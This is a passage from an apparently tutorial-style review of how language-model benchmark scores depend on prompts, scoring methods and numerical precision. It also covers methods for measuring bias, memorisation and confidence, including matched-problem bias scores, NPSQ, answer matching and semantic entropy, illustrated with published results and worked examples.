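Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven post-trained models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers by conventional methods, which for multiple-choice questions meant using the likelihoods of the options, and also had another model judge whether the written answer matched the correct one. On ARC Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy across the templates was 28 points with likelihood scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

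Several templates required a sentence such as "I have chosen option B". With these templates, the probability of an option letter as the first token is a poor guide to what the model will write, as *My Answer is C* also reports.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation between prompts, likelihood | Rank correlation between prompts, judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
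| ARC Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean the four open models ranked in the same order under every prompt. For the last column, people marked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

The judge did not remove all the instability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rankings still varied considerably, and 48% of Gemma's answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. The model always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these changes. As with option order, they can cancel out in the average accuracy.

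*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also supports Hua and colleagues' point about scoring. Accuracy on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings, and prompt effects accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies hit the length limit before giving an answer. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompt effects to 70%.

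Sclar and colleagues' results show that rigid answer matching makes models look more sensitive to format than they are. A single format change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases when the reply had to begin with the expected text, and in 11% when they ranked the options by probability. But the 11% reflects real changes in the probabilities. Hua and colleagues have shown that written answers are steadier than older results suggested. That is reassuring for evaluators who want to know what a model will tell a user, but not for those who use likelihoods to measure preference or confidence, because the likelihoods changed with the format.

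### Newer models and written reasoning

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models from 2025 alongside open ones. They altered benchmark questions in ways that should preserve the answer. They used a model judge to check a sample, and also used people for the riskiest changes. The figures below show how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst variant of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

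| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or newlines | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding had little effect on the commercial models, but word-level changes still lowered their scores by several points. Paraphrasing did little harm except to GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, which they note may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Awkward human rewordings could therefore lower scores more. A single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

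Chain of thought made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to changes in wording. Three of the most harmful word-level changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.8 points without chain of thought and 2.4 points with it. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results do not show how it would perform with a long chain of thought.

Other evidence on reasoning is mixed and comes from narrower tests. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) covers vision-language models that score how far a task attempt has progressed. Turning reasoning on made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrased instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports only modest changes in accuracy across five versions of the general instructions given to a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason about mathematics.

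Choices without a right answer can also be stable under rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes scenarios such as rain falling on a watercolour and a dog, where the model says which it would attend to first. Across 262 paraphrased scenarios, four models on their lowest thinking setting showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living subject first. The researchers discarded every paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, so the result applies only to careful rewording. No study here establishes that long reasoning makes a model insensitive to wording in general.

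### Testing with several prompts

The remedy is to write a set of equivalent prompts before seeing any results and score every question under all of them. Messing requires the prompts to share the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. A prompt that asks for a chain of thought therefore belongs in a separate comparison. On ARC Challenge, Hua and colleagues got much the same results from 12 templates as from more than 100. The evaluator should also check that the scoring program could read an answer before marking it wrong.

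Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions under four prompts chosen this way:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 78% | 70% | 74% | 66% | 72% | 5.2 |
| Model Y | 73% | 74% | 72% | 73% | 73% | 0.8 |
| X minus Y | +5 | −4 | +2 | −7 | −1 | 5.5 |

A paper that used only prompt 1 would report that X leads by 5 points, and one that used only prompt 4 would report that Y leads by 7. Averaged over all four prompts, Y leads by 1 point. The choice of prompts gives that lead a standard error of 5.5/√4, or about 2.7 points, so the data don't establish which model is better on average. They do suggest that Y is less sensitive to the prompt.

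The evaluator should report the mean and standard deviation of scores across prompts, and can add the highest and lowest scores along with the number of prompts. The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of prompts, so a gap from ten prompts is not comparable to one from 320.

More questions cannot make up for having only one prompt. In a simplified version of Messing's formula, with N questions, V prompts and R repeated runs, the variance of a model's mean score is

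Var(mean) = σ²_question / N + σ²_prompt / V + σ²_interaction / (N × V) + σ²_run / (N × V × R)

Here σ²_question measures differences in difficulty between questions, σ²_prompt measures how much better some prompts are overall, and σ²_interaction measures how much prompts help on some questions and hurt on others. The last term is variation between repeated runs. Increasing N does not reduce σ²_prompt / V. If Model X's scores vary by about 5 points between prompts, a score from one prompt has an error of about 5 points, no matter how many questions it covers. When Messing scored pairs of chatbot replies using one judge and one prompt, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 pairs, and that percentage fell as the sample grew.

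#### Prompt variation and question difficulty

A steady average does not guarantee steady answers. If a model gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right out of four under one prompt, and 1, 2 and 4 right under another, its accuracy is 75% both times even though half of its marks changed. Romanou and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the variance of the marks, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

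total variance = variance of the questions' average marks + average variance within a question

The questions' average marks are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and these averages have a variance of 0.0625. The variances within the questions are 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The total variance is therefore 0.1875. Two thirds of it comes from changing the prompt and one third from differences between questions.

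In *Brittlebench*, the within-question share was about half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so these figures may include variation that would have occurred even with identical wording.

Within-question variation can arise because one prompt is better throughout or because different prompts suit different questions. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, distinguishes these cases using two gaps. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst prompt on each question, averaged over questions. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst prompt's average score. The share of local variation that no fixed ranking of prompts can explain is

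1 − global gap / local gap

In the four-question example, the local gap is 0.5 and the global gap is 0, so the share is 100%. Sadrieh found an average share of 54% across four models, and over 70% on some tasks. Searching for the best prompt would therefore leave much of the instability on individual questions unchanged.

As with option order, repeated runs of the same prompt provide a baseline. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same kind of split to repeated answers and recommends analyzing the difference between two models' scores on each question, which cancels variation in difficulty that affects both models. Differences between whole runs can understate how much individual answers change. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), they explained only about 1% of the variance on reasoning benchmarks, but about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and that would include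 changes on individual questions that cancel out within a run.

### Numerical variation

Log-probabilities can differ slightly even when the prompt is the same. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the total. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

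A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and different chips and software group them differently. The grouping can also depend on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. A commercial model's log-probabilities can therefore change with the amount of other traffic.

Lower precision makes the rounding coarser. Many models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If a server stores logits in this format, logits of 20.05 and 20.00 both become 20.00. Two options whose probabilities should differ by 5% are then tied, and the software may take whichever comes first.

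The rule for a change of prompt also applies to rounding. If the error in each log-probability is at most e, two options can swap places only when their margin is less than 2e. With an error of up to 0.02, options with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.39 could swap places, because their margin of 0.025 is less than 0.04. The syllogism's margin of 0.69 is far too large for rounding to reverse. In answer-text scoring, the errors of several tokens can add up, so long answers need a wider margin.

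Written reasoning can magnify a tiny error, because one changed token alters the context for every token after it. If rounding changed one token in 1,000, a chain of 2,000 tokens would have only about a 14% chance of coming out the same. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which rounding differences made accuracy at temperature zero vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

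Evaluators who run a model themselves can calculate the final probabilities in 32-bit precision and report the hardware, software and batch size. They can also estimate the numerical error by scoring the same prompts at several batch sizes. If the difference between two options' probabilities is smaller than the variation between those runs, evaluators should record a tie.

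## Measuring a model's preference for an answer

If a model favours "valid" for the diamond syllogism under every option order and every reasonable wording, its preference on that problem is stable, but the cause is still unknown. The evaluator can look for the cause by changing a feature that should not affect the answer, such as whether the argument is about diamonds or invented objects, and measuring how far the model's choices shift.

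### The matched-problem score

The evaluator writes a control set of problems without the feature and a treatment set with it. Each problem has a target option, which the model should choose more often in the treatment set if it has the suspected bias. With k target choices among N problems in each set, the bias score is

score = k_treatment / N_treatment − k_control / N_control

If a model chooses the target on 90% of treatment problems and 70% of control problems, its score is 0.20. A model that chooses the target at the same rate in both sets scores 0, however high that rate is. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

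Counting choices ignores how strongly the model prefers an answer. Suppose there are two options and the target's probability is 0.30 on every control problem and 0.45 on every treatment problem. The target is never the top choice, so the count gives a score of 0, but the average probability has risen by 0.15. If the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51 instead, the count gives the maximum score of 1, although the average has risen by only 0.02. The average probability is also how often, on average, the model would choose the target if it sampled its answers at temperature 1, while the count describes a model that always gives its top answer.

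The same difference between shares can reflect different changes in preference. A rise from 50% to 70% scores 0.20, and a rise from 90% to 98% scores 0.08. In log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), the second rise is twice as large (1.70 against 0.85). *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* cites a long-standing complaint from psychology that changes from different baselines are not readily comparable. Evaluators should publish both shares and the difference.

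### Three human biases in language models

Itzhak and colleagues used this design to test for three biases that psychologists have documented in people.

| Task | Control | Treatment | Control problems | Treatment problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect | Two products | The same two and an inferior third | 432 | 5,184 |
| Certainty effect | $4,000 with a 20% chance, or $3,000 with a 25% chance | $4,000 with an 80% chance, or $3,000 for certain | 336 | 504 |
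| Belief bias | Syllogisms about invented objects | Syllogisms about real objects | 672 | 672 |

In the decoy task, one phone might cost $130 with a quality rating of 40 and another $350 with a rating of 60. The treatment adds a third phone that is worse than the second but still rated above the first. Nobody should want the third phone, but adding it tends to make people choose the second, which is the target. Itzhak and colleagues also used frying pans, cars and real estate, and calculated separate scores for when the target was the cheaper of the original two products and when it was the more expensive.

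In the certainty task, the target is the $3,000 option. The treatment multiplies both options' chances by four, which makes the $3,000 certain. A cautious person could reasonably choose $3,000 both times, but because both chances rise by the same factor, switching to it only when it becomes certain is inconsistent under standard decision theory.

The belief task has two scores, belief-valid and belief-invalid. Belief-valid is the rise in correct answers when a valid argument has a believable conclusion instead of invented words. For invalid arguments, the paper's formula uses unbelievable conclusions, but its main example, the diamond syllogism, has a believable one, so it is unclear which comparison the belief-invalid scores measure.

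Itzhak and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further on requests paired with suitable responses. DaVinci is the original GPT-3. DaVinci-003 had both instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Model | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty | Belief-valid | Belief-invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (base) | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
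| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 (base) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral (base) | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Certainty and belief scores were higher after tuning in all three families, although the difference in certainty between T5 and Flan-T5 was not statistically significant. The decoy scores were mixed. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.20 for certainty, 0.15 for belief-valid and 0.41 for belief-invalid, each somewhat below DaVinci-003 in the same format, but its score of 0.38 for the expensive decoy target was much higher than DaVinci-003's 0.00.

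A positive score means that a model's choices moved in the direction found in human experiments. Because no people answered the same problems, DaVinci-003's score of 0.67 does not show whether it is more or less biased than people.

### Did tuning create the biases?

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies these biases. That follows only if the base models' low scores mean that the feature had little effect on a working preference, and there are reasons to doubt this.

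DaVinci chose the last option almost every time in the decoy task, whatever it was. The problems covered every order of the options, so the target came last in half of the two-option control problems and a third of the three-option treatment problems. Always choosing the last option would therefore score 0.33 − 0.50, or −0.17. DaVinci scored −0.17 and −0.15, so position bias accounts for nearly all of both scores. In the certainty task, always choosing the last option would score exactly 0.00, as DaVinci did, so a model could get that score without comparing the payments at all.

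Belief scores have the same weakness. A model that calls every argument valid scores 0 because it ignores the content, but it also ignores the logic. This may explain the odd finding that the GPT-3 models became more biased as they became more accurate, since a model's beliefs can interfere only if it responds to what an argument says.

Itzhak and colleagues also scored the two groups of models differently. They ranked the base models' answers by likelihood with a prior correction, but read the tuned models' answers from generated text. In a small check, they scored the tuned models by corrected likelihood too and found similar results. This makes it less likely that the difference in scoring produced the whole gap, but they published no figures for the check.

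Another test is to put examples in the prompt, which can show a base model the format without training it. Most base models still scored low, but Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 that Mistral-Instruct scored without examples. In Mistral at least, the bias may have been present before tuning but hidden by the unfamiliar format.

A score can also be low because the model's preference in the control is too strong. Flan-T5 chose the more expensive product in nearly 100% of the control problems, so a decoy had almost no room to raise that share. The highest possible score is 1 minus the control share, or about 0 here. Flan-T5's score of −0.18 came from cases where it switched to the decoy, which was worse than the product it had been choosing. To avoid this ceiling, an evaluator could adjust the prices until the model chooses each product about half the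 time in the control.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, returned to the question with models whose training data is public. In OLMo-7B, tuning lowered the certainty score from 0.00 to −0.13 and the belief-valid score from 0.04 to −0.32, but raised the belief-invalid score from 0.00 to 0.53. If the belief scores follow the published formula, both belief-score changes mean that the tuned model rejected more arguments about real objects, whether or not they were valid. That would be a tendency to answer "invalid" rather than a bias towards believable conclusions.

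Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky then tuned OLMo and T5 on each other's instruction data, repeated the training with three random seeds, and scored the models on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The random seed also made some difference. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases and that tuning changes how they appear. This conclusion fits Mistral's result better than the idea that tuning creates the biases.

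### Belief bias in newer models

The strongest models no longer show much belief bias on short syllogisms. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning*, 14 models were on average 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B, the difference was under 2 points, and each got at least 97% right in both cases.

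The larger differences combine the effect of belief with any tendency to answer "invalid". Syllogisms about invented objects count as having unbelievable conclusions. The published totals imply that, as a result, 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that always answered "invalid" would get 78% of the first group right and 26% of the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points.

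Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting 16% of the valid arguments and about 2% of the invalid ones. If it had applied those rates whether or not the conclusion was believable, the gap would have been about 43 points, so belief accounts for only about 4 of its 46.9 points. Gemma 3 27B leaned the other way, accepting 93% of valid arguments and 54% of invalid ones. Those rates alone would give a score of −25, but the published score is −13.7, so Gemma probably favours believable conclusions despite its negative score.

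A more balanced design avoids this problem. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. They compared accuracy separately within valid and invalid arguments and averaged the two differences:

content effect = ½ × [(A(valid, true) − A(valid, false)) + (A(invalid, false) − A(invalid, true))]

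Here A is accuracy, and "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. A uniform bias towards "valid" raises accuracy equally on both kinds of valid argument and lowers it equally on both kinds of invalid argument, so it cancels out.

Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 60.9% of those with a false conclusion. It rejected 98.0% of invalid arguments with a false conclusion and 67.5% of those with a true conclusion. These differences of 39.1 and 30.5 points average to a content effect of 0.348. With a chain of thought, the effect fell to 0.096, and for Qwen3-14B it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

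Bertolazzi and colleagues also found two directions in the models' internal numbers, one that separates "valid" verdicts from "invalid" ones and one that separates "true" from "false". In their two main models, the average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Adding the direction for truth could reverse a verdict on validity, and models with more similar directions tended to have larger content effects. The intervention is stronger evidence about the cause than a change in choices, because it altered the process that produces the answer.

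A chain of thought does not always prevent the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the written reasoning often had the same bias as direct answers, even though the prompt told the model to ignore plausibility. In some cases the reasoning cited that birds are not cows, as if this determined whether the argument was valid. The two results are compatible, since Qwen2.5-32B still accepted 13% of invalid arguments with true conclusions after reasoning step by step.

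The SemEval-2026 competition used 960 syllogisms balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the ranking formula:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The penalty is severe even when the content effect is small. If accuracy and content effect are both in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 with no content effect and 56 with a content effect of one point. On a small test, a few questions could cause that drop, so reporting accuracy and content effect separately is more informative.

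Syllogisms are also an easy case, because the model only has to judge a finished argument. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models for confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to an earlier conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Thinking mode suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

### Does the question affect the choice?

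Matched problems show how much an irrelevant feature affects a preference. An evaluator also needs to know whether the relevant part, the question, affects it. The simplest check is an options-only test, which shows the model the options without the question and asks it to choose.

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models with and without the question, using 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All the models did well above chance when they saw only the answer choices, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of the ARC items right. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy significantly in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the question, but in only 15 without it.

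In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question, which asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. It chose the engine, the correct answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. Wrong options that give away the answer like this can make a model appear to know chemistry.

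Other successes took more skill. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the reasoning texts and found models recalling facts, eliminating false statements and inferring the missing question. When a model tried to guess the question on ARC, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time if the model answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly. The models may have seen some of these questions in training, although no guess repeated one word for word. A high options-only score is therefore a reason to be wary of a benchmark, but it does not show that a model ignores the question when given one.

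#### What the options give away

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much information the options contain. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right option without seeing the question and tested it on held-out items.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
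| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag meant to have fewer such problems. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options that MMLU-Pro adds to MMLU, and they seem to differ from the right answers in ways a model can learn. These figures don't estimate how much ordinary models exploit such flaws. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the options.

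#### The normalised probability shift

An evaluator with access to log-probabilities can estimate how much the question affects each choice. Cho and colleagues compare the log-probability of an option x given the question Q and the other input C, which may include the list of options, with its log-probability given C alone. They split the margin between the top two options into the part that was there without the question and the part that the question added. A choice is "choice-sensitive" if more than half of the margin was there without the question. In models with up to 72 billion parameters, about 50% to 60% of choices were choice-sensitive under answer-text scoring, and about 20% to 40% were when the prompt listed the options.

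Their Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ) divides the change that the question causes by the largest rise possible:

NPSQ = (log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)) / (−log P(x | C))

It is 0 if the question makes no difference, 1 if the question makes the option certain, and negative if the question makes the option less likely.

For the syllogism, suppose that "valid" and "invalid" have probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 without the argument, and 0.60 and 0.30 with it. The log-probability of "valid" rises by 2.71 out of a possible 3.22, so its NPSQ is 0.84. The log-probability of "invalid" rises by 3.40 out of a possible 4.61, so its NPSQ is 0.74. NPSQ and the prior correction both remove the initial lean, but only NPSQ divides each rise by the possible rise. As a result, "valid" has the higher NPSQ even though "invalid" scores higher under the prior correction.

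To test NPSQ, Cho and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with irrelevant text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct chose "Hello, everyone." as the ending for 93% of HellaSwag passages when options were scored by raw likelihood, but for less than 0.2% when they were scored by NPSQ. The method worked less well when the prompt listed the options. On MMLU, an option telling the model to ignore the others and choose a particular letter received 27% of answers under ordinary letter scoring and 10% under NPSQ.

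NPSQ raised accuracy under answer-text scoring, slightly lowered it when the options were visible, and changed the ranking of the models. The small drop makes sense because NPSQ removes the help that visible options give, whether or not that help is legitimate. The score is best used to find questions where the model's preference depended mostly on the options, and it is a poor guide to what the model will answer.

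### Matching free answers

Another solution is to withhold the options. In answer matching, the model under test reads only the question and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. Marking is easier than solving the problem because the second model has the reference answer.

Chandak and colleagues compared several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B on hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured each method's agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

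| Method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, 1.7-billion-parameter marker | 0.97 |
| A much larger model judging without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option's text | 0.07 |

In 85% of the disagreements under multiple choice, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer itself. Judging each option separately gave about 50% accuracy, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its agreement of 0.43 means it often gave credit for different questions. Likelihood scoring probably did worst because it gives the model no chance to work through the problem.

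Without answer options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points across models, and some rankings changed. Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter replies when they had no options to go through.

The method requires questions that have one correct answer and make clear, without the options, what kind of answer is expected. This requirement ruled out more than half of the questions Chandak and colleagues examined and left a larger share from science and mathematics. They did not test whether a model could get marked correct by giving a vague reply or several answers at once.

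For the syllogism, the evaluator could give the premises about diamonds and gems and ask what follows about diamonds and transparency. The right answer is that nothing follows. A model that replies "some diamonds are transparent" has made the same error as before, but this time the prompt didn't suggest the conclusion. To measure preference as well as correctness, the evaluator can sample many replies, group those that mean the same thing and count the replies in each group.

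A correct answer can come with faulty reasoning. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 decided whether the statements in each of 256 syllogisms could all be true together and drew a diagram of overlapping circles to explain its decision. Its decision was correct 99.6% of the time, but its decision and explanation were both correct only 93.4% of the time. For the smaller GPT-5 nano, the figures were 97.7% and 62.5%.

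### Memorised answers

A model that has memorised a problem can pass both of these checks. The question has a large effect on its preference because it recognises the question, and it can write the answer without seeing the options. To detect memorisation, the evaluator has to change the problem so that the method stays the same but the memorised answer is wrong. For example, if a model may have memorised that 347 × 68 is 23,596, the evaluator can ask for 349 × 68, which is 23,732.

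Mondorf and Plank's 2024 survey describes several studies of this kind. One turned problems from a mathematics benchmark into templates that generate new versions with the same underlying method, and models performed inconsistently across the versions. Another found that models were worse at adding two-digit numbers in number bases that are rare in training data. A third found that models did better on arithmetic involving numbers that appeared more often in their training text. Mondorf and Plank concluded that memorisation probably explained much of the models' apparent success. Their evidence comes from models available in 2024 or earlier, so the tests are now more useful than that conclusion.

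Changing the numbers can make a problem harder, so a lower score on the new version doesn't prove memorisation. The evaluator should first check that the two versions are equally difficult for people, or for a model that could not have seen the original. New problems can also fail to reveal a shortcut. A model that has learned that "some" in both premises usually means an invalid argument will still be right on new syllogisms with new nouns. An evaluator would need problems on which that rule gives the wrong answer to expose it.

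### Comparing models with people

An evaluator can also compare a model's whole distribution over the answers with the distribution of people's answers. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, did this for 3,202 four-option school and college-style questions, each answered by at least 50 students. They left out the correct answer and correlated the model's probabilities for the three wrong options with the shares of students who chose them.

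For models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.37 under answer-letter scoring and between 0.13 and 0.18 under answer-text scoring. Liu and colleagues suggest that answer-letter scoring produced higher correlations because it presents all the options together, as students see them. The models' apparent resemblance to people therefore depends partly on the scoring procedure.

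When models answered incorrectly under letter scoring, they chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Model size made little difference. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen made 1,781 errors, of which 52% matched the students' most common wrong answer, while the 72-billion-parameter version made 435, of which 59% matched.

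This result is useful to teachers who need believable wrong options, but it is weaker evidence that models and students reason alike, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a question asks for 1/2 + 1/3, and both students and a model favour 2/5. The students may have added the tops and bottoms separately. The model may have done the same, but the mistake may also have appeared in its training text, or 2/5 may look like the most natural option. An options-only test, which leaves out the sum, would help. If the model still favours 2/5, its choice can be explained without the students' misconception.

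A model's distribution over answers can also match that of a group of people but mean something different. If 60% of students choose B and 40% choose C, every student may be certain of their answer. A model that gives B a probability of 0.6 is a single system whose answer would vary from one sample to the next. Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents have to assume this variation resembles the differences between people.

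Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, give a reason to doubt that assumption. They asked nine open models to give probabilities for which of 300 US airports a given traveller would choose as a destination, and also tested choices of restaurants and products. When they repeated a prompt, each model's most probable answers quickly became stable. But the distributions differed between models, even within a family. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes, compared with 0.13 to 0.33 for one model under different prompts. The models cannot all match the same group of travellers, so a stable distribution from one of them is not evidence of what people prefer, which requires data from the people themselves.

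## Measuring a model's confidence in an answer

A model may prefer "valid" to "invalid" by two to one or by a thousand to one. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups methods for measuring the strength of such a preference by whether they use token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or the model's own statement of its confidence. These methods can give very different figures for the same answer.

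One small example is enough to compute them all. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the two premises of the diamond syllogism and asks what follows about diamonds and transparency. In this invented case, the model has only four possible replies, of which the second and third are correct:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Some diamonds are transparent" | 0.40 |
| "Nothing follows" | 0.35 |
| "No conclusion follows" | 0.20 |
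| "All diamonds are transparent" | 0.05 |

### Top probability, margin and entropy

The simplest measure is the probability of the most likely answer:

top probability = max_a P(a | q) = 0.40

It treats all the remaining probability as uncertainty, wherever that probability sits. The margin considers only the closest rival:

margin = log P(top answer | q) − log P(second answer | q) = −0.92 − (−1.05) = 0.13

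Entropy takes in the whole distribution and measures how widely it is spread:

H = −Σ_a P(a | q) × log P(a | q) = 1.21

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. With four answers, the maximum is log 4, or 1.39. An entropy of 1.21 means the model's replies are as spread out as if it were choosing among *e*^1.21, or about 3.3, equally likely answers.

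*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, applies the same entropy formula to the next token, with logarithms to base 2. Entropy over tokens differs from entropy over answers, because a model can split its probability between "Nothing" and "No" as the opening word even if both lead to the same answer.

When there are only two options and their probabilities add up to 1, these three measures always rank questions in the same order, because the top probability fixes the other one. With more options they can disagree:

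| Distribution | Top probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| One answer at 0.50, five at 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 1.50 |

The top answer has the same probability in both cases. The model is more confident in the second case when measured by the margin, because no other single answer has a probability close to the top one, but less confident when measured by entropy, because the remaining probability is spread over more answers.

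### Semantic entropy and agreement between samples

None of these measures recognises that "Nothing follows" and "No conclusion follows" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning, adds up the probabilities within each group c, and takes the entropy over the groups:

P(c | q) = Σ_{a in c} P(a | q)

semantic entropy = −Σ_c P(c | q) × log P(c | q)

The groups have probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, so the semantic entropy is 0.85, compared with an entropy of 1.21 before grouping. Grouping the replies by meaning also changes the most probable answer from a wrong one to the right one.

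Evaluators commonly group two replies together if each implies the other. "All diamonds are transparent" implies "Some diamonds are transparent", but not the reverse, so they go in separate groups. Evaluators usually use another model to make this judgement, and its mistakes affect the score.

Without access to probabilities, an evaluator can sample n replies and count:

agreement = number of replies with the most common answer / n

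If 20 replies happen to match the distribution exactly, 11 of them say that nothing follows, so agreement is 0.55. Counting exact wordings instead would give 8 out of 20, or 0.40. The result also depends on the temperature.

"Self-consistency" can refer to this count, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term for the average confidence that the model states in the replies giving the majority answer. If the stated confidence in those 11 replies averages 90%, the score is 0.90 instead of 0.55.

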